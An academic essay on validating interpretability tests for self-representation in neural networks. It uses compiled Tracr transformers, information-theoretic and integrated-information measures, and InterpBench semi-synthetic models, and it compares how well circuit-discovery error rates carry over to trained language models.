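In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding had properties of the input in mind, such as whether a word is a noun, but the criteria can also be applied to a property of the network, such as the value of d.

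The criterion of use separates the two networks. If an experimenter runs both on xx and sets m to 0 while leaving d at 1, the answering network outputs that the letters differ. The reporting network still outputs that they match, but it reports that d is 0. So the answering network uses m to compare the letters, while the reporting network uses it to report on d. A test based on this difference would make no mistakes on the suite, but that would mean little, because the test applies the same standard that made the reporting network the positive control.

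The two networks can also be wrong about different things. After the same intervention, the reporting network's record is wrong about d, while the answering network is wrong about the letters. Because the copy is exact, neither error would occur without an experimenter's intervention, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible.

The report may not be about d. On every normal input, d is 1 exactly when the letters match, so the "report" might just be a second answer about the letters. If the experimenter forces d to 0 on xx and lets m follow, the report is 0, which is true of d and false of the letters. Whether this is a correct report or a wrong answer depends on what the output is for, which the wiring doesn't determine. In the theory Harding draws on, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, an output's purpose depends on which behaviours selection or learning has stabilised.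 A compiled network has undergone neither, so only the builder's intention makes the output a report. The case that a network reports on d would be stronger if its training had included cases in which someone disturbed d, and had rewarded it for matching d instead of the letters.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the error criterion and drops misrepresentation from its requirements. Its example is a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so the accuracy of a representation doesn't by itself explain success or failure. The paper instead requires that a state play a causal role in robust behaviour related to what it represents, and argues that this should hold across a range of tasks.

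By that standard the reporting network is a rather weak positive control, because m supports only one kind of behaviour. A better control would use m in several ways. It might report d when asked, compare m with an answer it had already given, and correct the answer if the two didn't match. These extra uses would also make it harder to dismiss the report as a second answer about the letters.

### What compiled transformers leave out

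RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer runs through its layers once. During that pass, a later layer can't affect an earlier one. In the reporting network, d can affect m, but m can't affect d until the network has produced an output and read it back in. Tracr therefore can't build a network with feedback inside a single pass, so it can't provide a positive control for a theory that explains self-awareness by recurrent processing. It also can't build a state whose parts depend on each other at the same time.

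Compiled transformers also lack layer normalisation, which most trained transformers use to keep their activations at a steady scale. In a common version called RMSNorm, the network divides a list of activations by its root mean square before a layer reads it, so every variable depends slightly on all the others. Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions, one for d and one for an unrelated variable m. If both are 1, the root mean square is 1 and the next layer reads m as 1. If an experimenter sets d to 0, the root mean square falls to 0.71 and the layer reads m as 1.41. An intervention test that counted any change in m as a positive result would flag both the unrelated network and the recomputing network, so it would be wrong about all four negative controls. The effect is much smaller in a wide residual stream, but a test for language models still needs a threshold that allows for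 it, and experimenters can't use compiled transformers to choose that threshold.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled programs into language models that do use RMSNorm. The circuit stores a fixed reference value next to each quantity it computes. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so their ratio stays the same. Sah used this method to add arithmetic circuits, without any training, to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits scored 99.17 and 100 per cent on 1,200 six-digit arithmetic problems. A researcher could probably use the same method to put a monitor and its target inside a real language model. But Sah gave the circuits their own extra dimensions, so the new variables would still be separate from everything the model had learned.

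The separation between variables is the most serious limit for the same-order theory. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* attributes the right angles between variables partly to RASP itself, which uses distinct categories and all-or-nothing attention. In the reporting network, an experimenter can delete m without changing d. The two are therefore not integrated in Kriegel's sense, and a same-order theorist could reasonably count all five networks as negative controls.

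Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a way to make a compiled model harder to read. Each variable would then be spread over many units, as in a trained network. But rotation preserves right angles, so d and m would still be separate, and a linear probe would find them as easily as before.

Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a test, because compiled models are simpler than trained ones and their weights look quite different. They also warn that some methods might rely on features that only trained models have. Such a method could fail on a compiled transformer and still work on a language model.

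### Compressing compiled models

Real networks fit more variables into the residual stream by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues produced superposition in compiled models by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network applied this matrix when writing to the stream and its transpose when reading from it, and all other weights stayed fixed. The training loss gave equal weight to errors in the output and to differences between the compressed and original models at each layer.

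Compressing the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to 6 caused essentially no loss of performance, but compressing it further made it worse. In an eight-dimensional version, the variables that the program needs (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for a, b and c, which the program never uses, disappeared, and the dimensions for position overlapped. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not pick out the useful variables in this way.

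The input dimension for "x" and `is_x` also came to partly overlap. Lindner and colleagues suggest this is because the two carry similar information. In the reporting network, d and m carry identical information, so compression would probably make them overlap too.

This brings a record and its target closer together than Tracr can by itself, but it would probably not satisfy a same-order theorist. The two variables would overlap because overlapping saves space, as would two copies of the same fact about the input.

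Overlap also makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose compression leaves the directions for d and m at an angle of 60 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so adding 1 along the direction for d adds 0.5 to the reading along the direction for m. This would happen even in the recomputing network, where nothing computes m from d. The experimenter would see the reading for m change and might wrongly conclude that m depends on d.

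Compression can also change how a network does its task. Lindner and colleagues compressed a transformer compiled from `sort_unique`, a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The program finds each number's position by counting how many numbers are no larger, stores the result in a variable called `target_pos`, and moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction.

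Most of the discrepancy came from `target_pos`. The original model gives each possible position its own dimension and sets the correct one to 1. The compressed model seems to store the position as a single number instead. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed model.

Compressing the reporting network would create the same problem. Correct answers and reports would not prove that m still recorded d, because the compressed network might have learned to compute the report from the letters. The builder would have to check this with probes and interventions, the same tests whose error rates the network was meant to help measure.

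## Information measures on small networks of known wiring

Compiled transformers are deterministic, so the input settles the value of every variable inside the network. This makes it hard to detect a monitor variable by measuring information. A target variable d and a monitor variable m can have high mutual information just because both depend on the input x. The usual remedy is conditional mutual information,

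I(d;m|x) = H(d|x) − H(d|m,x),

which is how much m reveals about d to someone who already knows x. In a deterministic network, someone who knows x can work out d without looking at m. Both terms are then zero, whatever the wiring.

Both problems arise in the five compiled networks. If the four inputs are equally likely, m has 1 bit of mutual information with d in every network except the unrelated one. Conditioning on the letters removes the false positive for the recomputing network, but it also reduces the reporting network's score to zero.

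### A noisy target

Noise solves part of the problem. Suppose the network computes a fair bit a from the input, and d is a copy of a that flips with probability 0.1. Someone who knows the input now knows a but is still unsure about d, by

H(d|x) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The scores then depend on what m does.

| What m does | I(d;m) | I(d;m\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies d for a report | 1 | 0.469 |
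| Recomputes a from the input | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copies d for a report, with a 10 per cent error rate of its own | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| Carries d to the ordinary answer | 1 | 0.469 |
| Copies a noisy variable that d also copies | 1 | 0.469 |

A variable that recomputes *a* and a monitor of *d* that makes its own mistakes both match *d* nine times out of ten, so each has 0.531 bits of plain mutual information with *d*. Conditioning on the input distinguishes them, because some of *d*'s flips show up in the monitor but none show up in the recomputed value.

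The last two rows of the table are false positives. When m carries d to the ordinary answer, it gets the same score as a perfect monitor. The measure would therefore count any layer that reads a noisy layer as monitoring it. In the last row, the noise enters before the network computes d, so d and m share flips although neither reads the other. An experimenter can rule out this second case by adding random flips to d directly, since those can reach m only through d. But like the interchange intervention, this test cannot distinguish monitoring from ordinary use.

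### Error rates for transfer entropy

Neuroscientists often record a network over time and look for influence between its units with transfer entropy, a form of conditional mutual information. In its one-step version,

TE(X→Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | Yₜ),

it is how much X's present value helps to predict Y's next value, for someone who already knows Y's present value. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that this is not a measure of information flow, because it credits a single source with influences that belong to several sources jointly.

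Transfer entropy can miss an input to a self-monitoring unit. Suppose a unit m checks the network's own work by recording whether two internal variables, d and k, agree. If d and k are independent fair bits, m is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of d, so the transfer entropy from d to m is zero, even though flipping d alone always flips m. Measuring d and k together would reveal the one bit of information they jointly carry about m, but the experimenter would have to know which pair to try.

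In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) measured the error rates of transfer entropy on networks whose wiring they could read. They used simulated evolution to produce Markov brains, which are small networks of binary neurons connected by logic gates. This yielded 98 networks that detected motion perfectly and 71 that perfectly located a sound from the delay between two sensors. They worked out from the gates which neurons influenced which, and compared these connections with the pairs of neurons that had transfer entropy above zero.

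| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False positive rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Correct detections per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False alarms per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

False alarms outnumbered correct detections on both tasks, even though the false positive rates were fairly low, because most pairs of neurons have no influence on each other. About 46 per cent of the flagged pairs were real influences in the motion circuits, and about 38 per cent in the sound circuits. Some false alarms reversed the true direction of influence, which can happen when a periodic signal creates accidental correlations.

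These results came from favourable conditions, with noise-free neurons and data covering every neuron and every possible input pattern. Even so, the false positive rate more than doubled between two tasks that used the same kind of network. The error rate for detecting self-monitoring would probably vary at least as much.

### Information that goes beyond the sensors

Conditioning on the input also plays a part in defining representation. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, start from the example of a digital camera. Its internal state matches the scene in front of it, but only because the state is a copy of what reached the sensor. They wanted a measure that would give the camera zero, and defined

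R = H(E:M|S),

the entropy that the environment E shares with the internal state M, given the sensors S. This is the same quantity as I(E;M|S). A network scores above zero only if its internal state says more about the world than its sensors currently do.

Marstaller and colleagues tested R on networks that control a simulated agent. Blocks fall diagonally through a 20 × 20 grid, and the agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so most readings could come from a block of either size, and the agent has to compare readings from different moments to tell which way the block is moving. Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four bits: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They evolved 200 Markov brains and 200 artificial neural networks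 for 10,000 generations. Each had 16 nodes, ten of them internal.

Average R and performance both rose over the generations in both kinds of network. At the end, the correlation between R and performance was 0.55 among the Markov brains and −0.10 among the neural networks, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks found it harder to store information because their units could only add up inputs and squash the total. The result could also mean that R is a poor guide to what those networks were doing. Nobody had an independent list of which nodes represented what, so performance had to serve as a proxy for ground truth.

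Marstaller and colleagues explicitly exclude information about a network's own past states from R. Someone could adapt the formula by replacing the environment with a target variable D inside the network, giving I(D;M|S). The internal state M would then have to leave out D, or the score would equal H(D|S), the uncertainty about D that remains given S.

A bigger difference is that the environment contains facts that the sensors don't show, such as the direction of a block, so R can be positive even in a deterministic network. A deterministic network has no such hidden facts about itself. Its starting state and its inputs so far determine its current state, so conditioning on all of these always gives zero. Conditioning only on the current sensors, as R does, creates false positives. For example, two units that separately store a sensor's previous reading can share 1 bit of information given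 the current reading, although neither receives input from the other. An experimenter would therefore have to condition on the whole input history and add noise to D.

### Measures of integration

Marstaller and colleagues also measured integration, the information each network processed as a whole beyond what its nodes processed individually. Integration rose in both kinds of network and ended up nearly the same, although the Markov brains had higher R and relied more on their internal states. So even in these small networks, integration was not a good guide to representation.

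The measure they used is a relative of integrated information, of which there are many versions. One of the simplest is the whole-minus-sum measure,

Φ = I(Xₜ₋₁ ; Xₜ) − Σₖ I(Pₖ,ₜ₋₁ ; Pₖ,ₜ),

where X is the state of the whole system and Pₖ is the state of its k-th part. It is the information that the system's past carries about its present, minus what each part's past carries about that part's own present. With more than two units, there are many ways to divide the system, and researchers usually choose the division that makes the least difference. Three networks of two binary units show how it works, assuming that all starting states are equally likely.

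| Network | Whole | Parts | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit keeps its own value | 2 bits | 1 + 1 bits | 0 bits |
| The units swap values | 2 bits | 0 + 0 bits | 2 bits |
| d takes a new random value, and m copies d's previous value | 1 bit | 0 + 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the network where each unit keeps its own value, every unit is a perfect record of its own past, and Φ is zero.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures on simulated networks of two and eight nodes. At each step, a node's new value is a weighted sum of the previous values plus random noise. They chose the weights and how strongly the noise was correlated between nodes. They divided every network in half, so that differences between the scores would come from the measures and not from how each one divides a network. Even on two nodes, with every weight set to 0.4, the measures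 responded very differently to correlated noise.

| Measure | What it captures | As the noise becomes more correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Information lost when the system is divided | Falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained when the system is divided | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information that only the parts together provide | Falls to zero |
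| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost in decoding the past if links between parts are ignored | Falls to zero |
| Geometric | Distance from the nearest model with disconnected parts | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between parts | Falls to zero |

Integrated synergy and the decoder-based measure share most of the properties that Mediano and colleagues list, differing only in whether there is an explicit formula for discrete and Gaussian systems. Both are non-negative, unchanged by rescaling the variables, and no greater than the total information that passes from one step to the next. On eight-node networks, however, they moved in opposite directions as noise became more correlated. In a network optimised for a high whole-minus-sum score, more correlated noise slightly raised integrated synergy and lowered the decoder-based measure. On randomly wired networks, averaged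 over 50 at each setting, it lowered integrated synergy and raised the decoder-based measure.

Agreement between measures can also be misleading. The geometric measure and integrated synergy ranked six eight-node layouts in the same order, with a one-way ring at the top and a fully connected network at the bottom. But they had responded differently to correlated noise in a two-node network, where one was unaffected and the other fell to zero.

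Jois and Nagaraj (2017), in *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, found a similar conflict in a small study with one run per network. An early version of Φ was 10.1 for an eight-node path, 20.3 for a one-way cycle and 40.5 for a two-way cycle. A measure based on how well the network's output compresses was 4.33 for all three, so it did not distinguish the path, which has no feedback, from the cycles.

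Mediano and colleagues favour integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density because these scored highest when the nodes were neither independent nor in lockstep. This criterion is a reasonable expectation of how a measure of integration should behave. However, it does not allow errors to be counted as Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did, because they could determine from the wiring which influences were real, whereas nobody can determine the correct amount of integration from the wiring without first defining integration.

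### The same behaviour with different integration

Integrated information theory has its own measure, φ. To calculate it, a researcher cuts connections in a system, replaces the cut inputs with noise, and works out how much less the system's current state constrains its past and future. The cut that reduces this constraint least, relative to the number of connections it removes, determines the score. Unlike the measures that Mediano and colleagues compared, φ depends on how the system would respond from every possible state, including states it rarely enters.

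He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two four-unit networks with identical input-output behaviour and different values of φ. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units make this calculation correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later. The output depends only on the input and the noise, because the starting states of the other units each enter the calculation twice and cancel out. It matches the input with probability 0.578.

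The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. Its output is unit 3 after two steps, which matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of 0 because nothing feeds into unit 1, so cutting the connections into unit 1 changes nothing. No number of input-output trials at this delay can distinguish the two networks, but recording one other unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin with the same behaviour at any chosen delay. The twin uses a separate layer of units for each time step and has a φ of 0.

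Matching internal activity doesn't determine integrated information (φ) either. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) take a feedback system of three logic gates with positive φ and construct a feed-forward system that goes through the same sequence of states under different labels but has zero φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives three small networks that all count eight inputs and have the same global dynamics but different causal structures.

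Critics use such pairs against theories that tie consciousness to internal structure. Their "unfolding argument", as Albantakis describes it, is that if someone could replace a conscious system's mechanisms with ones that aren't conscious and leave its outward responses unchanged, the original mechanisms can't be needed to explain the data. Albantakis and colleagues answer that the two networks in their own pair match only at one delay, and that a single internal recording distinguishes them. This supports using internal recordings to test networks, but it doesn't settle whether φ has anything to do with consciousness.

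φ can change abruptly even with full access to the network. If every unit in the recurrent network is right with the same probability, about 0.82, φ is 1.13 bits. An arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability lowers φ to 0.33, because a different cut then does the least damage per connection, and φ is the total damage from that cut. A test that flagged networks with φ above 0.5 would therefore give opposite results for two networks with the same wiring and almost the same behaviour.

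### Integration without a monitor

The recurrent network is integrated, but none of its units is a record of any other. If all states are equally likely, a unit's next value carries no information about the current value of any single one of its three inputs. Unit 1's next value does carry about 0.24 bits about whether an odd number of the other units are on. This is information about the network's own state, but unit 1 is only computing its next value from its inputs, as every unit in a recurrent network does.

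The compiled reporting network, by contrast, has a monitor but a φ of zero, because information flows only forwards during a pass. A test for reflexive structure based on φ would therefore flag the parity network and miss the reporting network, which is the positive control.

A same-order theorist could accept the zero for the reporting network, since its monitor and target aren't integrated, but would still object to flagging the parity network, which has no monitor. Test networks for this theory would need to include some that are integrated but have no monitor, some that have a monitor but aren't integrated, and some with both. The two units that swap values are about the smallest network with both, because each records the other and the pair is integrated. They are also about as simple as the two-neuron loop that Herzog and colleagues used to argue against recurrent processing, so anyone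 who labels them a positive control has to answer the small network argument.

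## Semi-synthetic transformers and transfer to trained ones

Compiled transformers have very different weights from trained ones. In a compiled transformer, most weights and activations are zero, no two variables share a direction, and the task uses only a small part of the available activations. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, doesn't fix this, because components that are all zeros stay all zeros. A test could therefore work on every compiled transformer but fail on trained ones.

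Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a known structure with realistic weights in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers. For 85 of them, they compiled a program with Tracr, then trained a new transformer by gradient descent to do the same task in the same steps. The remaining one performs a language task.

GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs. The other 59 come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), which published 121 programs with their compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer first asked GPT-4 to write all 121, but only 49 of its programs were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand. Unlike the random programs that Thurnherr and Riesen generated, these programs do recognisable things, such as checking whether each number in a list is prime.

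### Strict interchange intervention training

Before training, Gupta and colleagues match each attention head in the compiled transformer to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The matched components form the circuit, the part of the network that is supposed to do the task. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads are outside the circuit.

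Each training step takes a base input and a source input, and adjusts the weights to reduce three losses.

1. The interchange loss compares the two transformers after the same swap. Both run on the base input, but one component in the compiled transformer, and its match in the new one, take the values they have on the source input. The loss is the difference between the two outputs.
2. The strictness loss applies the same kind of swap to a component outside the circuit. The output should still be the correct answer for the base input, and the loss is any departure from it.
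3. The behaviour loss compares the new transformer's output with the correct answer when nothing is swapped.

An older method, interchange intervention training, has no strictness loss, so it never intervenes on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. If the circuit node computes 3x, the other two compute x + 2 and −x, and the network adds all three, it always gives the right answer. It also passes every swap of the circuit node. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the sum is 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which is 3 × 4 + 2. But the "+ 2" comes from outside the circuit, so swapping the x + 2 node gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 instead of the base answer of 5, an error that the strictness loss would penalise.

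Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until, on held-out inputs, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent and none of the swaps outside the circuit changed the output. For most of the later models, they swapped a random half of the outside components at once, to keep one from learning to act as a backup that becomes active when another is disturbed.

### How well the imposed circuits hold

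To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output became wrong for the base input. In 11 of the 16 main models, every circuit component had the maximum effect. No component outside the circuit changed more than 9 per cent of outputs, and in 12 models none changed any. In models trained without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

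Semi-synthetic transformers also have much more realistic weights than compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of weights for Lindner and colleagues' `frac_prevs` program using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained transformer was 0.16 for the semi-synthetic transformer and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran a method for finding circuits on each kind of model, disabled the components it rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different settings. The correlation with ordinary models' accuracies was 0.80 for semi-synthetic models and 0.57 for compiled ones. Models trained without the strictness loss did slightly better on both measures, so strictness may make models a little less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues think the differences are too small to interpret.

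Tests support the circuits less well when the experimenter sets a component to zero instead of swapping it. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of outputs, and for at least one component it changed all of them. The strictness loss allows this because it doesn't penalise an outside component for adding the same constant to the output whatever the input. Swapping the component or replacing it with its average preserves the constant, but zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, and add that many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable.

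Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once also causes problems. It reduced the `frac_prevs` model's accuracy to zero, with answers within 0.05 counted as correct. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a drastic change pushes any network into unfamiliar states. The main models had also been exposed to only one outside swap at a time, which probably contributed.

The builder of a compiled transformer can read its structure from the weights. For a semi-synthetic transformer, the evidence for its structure is that it passes the interchange interventions used in training. This is good enough for checking probes and information measures, which work differently from interchange interventions. Using these networks to check interchange interventions is partly circular, because they had to pass such interventions to get into the collection.

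Trained language models also spread a computation across more components. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified by hand the attention heads that do this. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping one of these heads changed the output only 2.8 per cent of the time on average, against 0.9 per cent for other components. A test that works when every relevant component has the maximum effect may miss effects this small.

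### Rankings that depend on the testbed

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) disables connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to find which components or connections it can switch off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between two inputs.

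The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit connection above one chosen randomly from outside the circuit. In the table, the effect size is the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
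| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beats the component version of subnetwork probing. In an earlier comparison, on a few tasks including hand-analysed circuits, the two did about equally well. Testing on known circuits may have revealed a difference that the earlier comparison missed. But Gupta and colleagues also noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. Small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing and EAP, which rely on gradients, and the results would then be weak evidence of how the methods compare on other networks. This can't be the whole explanation, since EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

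Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran all five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP-IG had the highest median score when they measured every method at the same ten circuit sizes. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC came first with 0.979, followed by EAP-IG with 0.975. Plain EAP, which had done badly against other methods in 2024, scored 0.960 and beat both versions of subnetwork probing. The ranking can therefore change depending on which networks are used and how the curve is drawn.

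A method can also have a high AUROC and still make many errors, because few connections belong to the circuit (5.7 per cent in the median network). When Tan and colleagues limited each method to as many connections as the true circuit has, 71 per cent of the connections ACDC selected were correct in the median case, and it found only 56 per cent of the circuit.

They also found the collection less varied than its size suggests. They set aside 48 networks as duplicates because these had the same circuits as eight others. The networks they kept, including eight they had trained themselves, fell into 23 groups of related cases. If each group counts as one independent trial, a test with no false alarms on any of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.12, at 95 per cent confidence.

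### Passing and failing

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, though the converse doesn't necessarily hold. They conclude that compiled transformers are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Passing on a known network is therefore only a minimum requirement for a test, and failing is strong evidence against it. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on leading language models.

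Some invented numbers show how the asymmetry works. Suppose half of all proposed tests work on trained networks. Of those that work, 95 per cent also pass on a known network, and of those that don't, 60 per cent pass anyway. The probability that a test works on trained networks is then

after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11.

A pass barely raises the probability that the test works above the initial 0.5, while a failure is close to decisive evidence that it doesn't. This result depends on the assumption that 95 per cent of working tests pass on the known network. If the network is so unusual that only 70 per cent of them pass, a test that fails still has a 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) ≈ 0.43 chance of working.

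Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give examples of both kinds of mismatch in *MIB*. They trained a semi-synthetic network on the task with Mary and John, and scored methods on it by AUROC. They then ran the same methods on language models, where there was no ground truth. There they measured how much the circuits each method found differed in behaviour from the full model, over a range of circuit sizes (0 is best).

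| Method | Known network (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

The information flow routes method keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, without intervening on the network. It scored the same as EAP-IG on the known network, but did worse than random choice on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Exact patching directly measures the effect of disabling each connection. It did worse than random choice on the known network and poorly on Qwen-2.5, but better than every other method on GPT-2.

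Exact patching was the best method for GPT-2, even though its results on the known network could have led someone to reject it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse on the known network because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. The scores also measure different things, because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. On the semi-synthetic networks that Tan and colleagues used, the connection version of subnetwork probing matched behaviour slightly better than EAP-IG but was worse at finding the true circuit.

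A test's failure on a known network is weaker evidence against the test when something about that network could explain the failure. The network's gradients may be unusually small, which an experimenter can check by comparing them with those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. The builder's label may be wrong, as it arguably is for components that matter only when zeroed. The network may also be defective, like the InterpBench network that Tan and colleagues excluded.

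Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on transfer in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the output matches the full model's when they replace everything outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits found by automatic methods and checked which one matched the model's answers more often on new inputs. They then counted how often the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

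| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | InterpBench | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average values | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The error rates on the known networks would have underestimated those on language models, by a factor of about two in the first two rows. The three replacements ranked in the same order on both, and the errors shared at least part of their cause. When the rest of the network is changed, a circuit's components receive unfamiliar inputs, which affects some circuits more than others. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favoring the better circuit in 47 of 50 cases on InterpBench and 49 of 50 on language models. The gap in error rates may not be entirely due to training, because the two sets also differ in tasks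 and candidate circuits.

### The same analysis without ground truth

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the conclusions of a circuit analysis depend on the analyst's choices. The study used GPT-2 small and, again, the task with Mary and John. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the replacement values and the score, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into one of nine claims about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

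Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim, reached in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, reached in 28.5 per cent, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. Using the same score throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4 per cent. Ignoring circuit size in the claims, and comparing only circuits of the same size, reduced it to 27.1 per cent.

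The 73.2 per cent is a rate of disagreement, not an error rate. If exactly one of the nine claims is true, at most 41.1 per cent of the analyses are right, but the results don't identify which claim it is. It is also possible that no single claim is true. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. Mahale replies that the circuits in this study were not interchangeable, because which examples one circuit got right barely predicted which ones another did. The analyses weren't arbitrary either, since circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones.

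Running the same grid of settings on a semi-synthetic network would give an error rate for each combination. Tests for self-representation have just as many settings, including the layer, the kind of probe and the threshold for a positive result. A result from a single combination on a language model may reflect the choice of settings as much as the model.

### Training a network to report on itself

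Strict interchange intervention training could also produce better controls for self-representation. In the compiled reporting network, the variable d records whether two letters match, the network uses d to answer, and a monitor variable m copies d for a report. The matched negative control computes m directly from the letters instead. Nobody appears to have trained this pair, but the three losses would specify it as follows.

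| Swapped during training | Reporting network | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answer and report are both correct | Answer and report are both correct |
| d | Answer and report both follow the new d | Only the answer follows the new d |
| m | Only the report follows the new m | Only the report follows the new m |
| A component outside the circuit | Neither changes | Neither changes |

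If the training succeeds, the two networks have realistic weights, behave identically on ordinary inputs, and differ only in what happens when someone changes d. The training also rewards reports that match d when d misdescribes the letters, which strengthens the case that the report is about d and isn't just a second answer about the letters.

The negative control would also need a check for copies of d that nothing reads. A component outside the circuit could hold such a copy, because the strictness loss penalises only changes in the output. A probe that found the copy would correctly show that the network contains the information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network's report uses it. To accurately label a control as having no monitor at all, the builder would have to add a loss that removes these copies.

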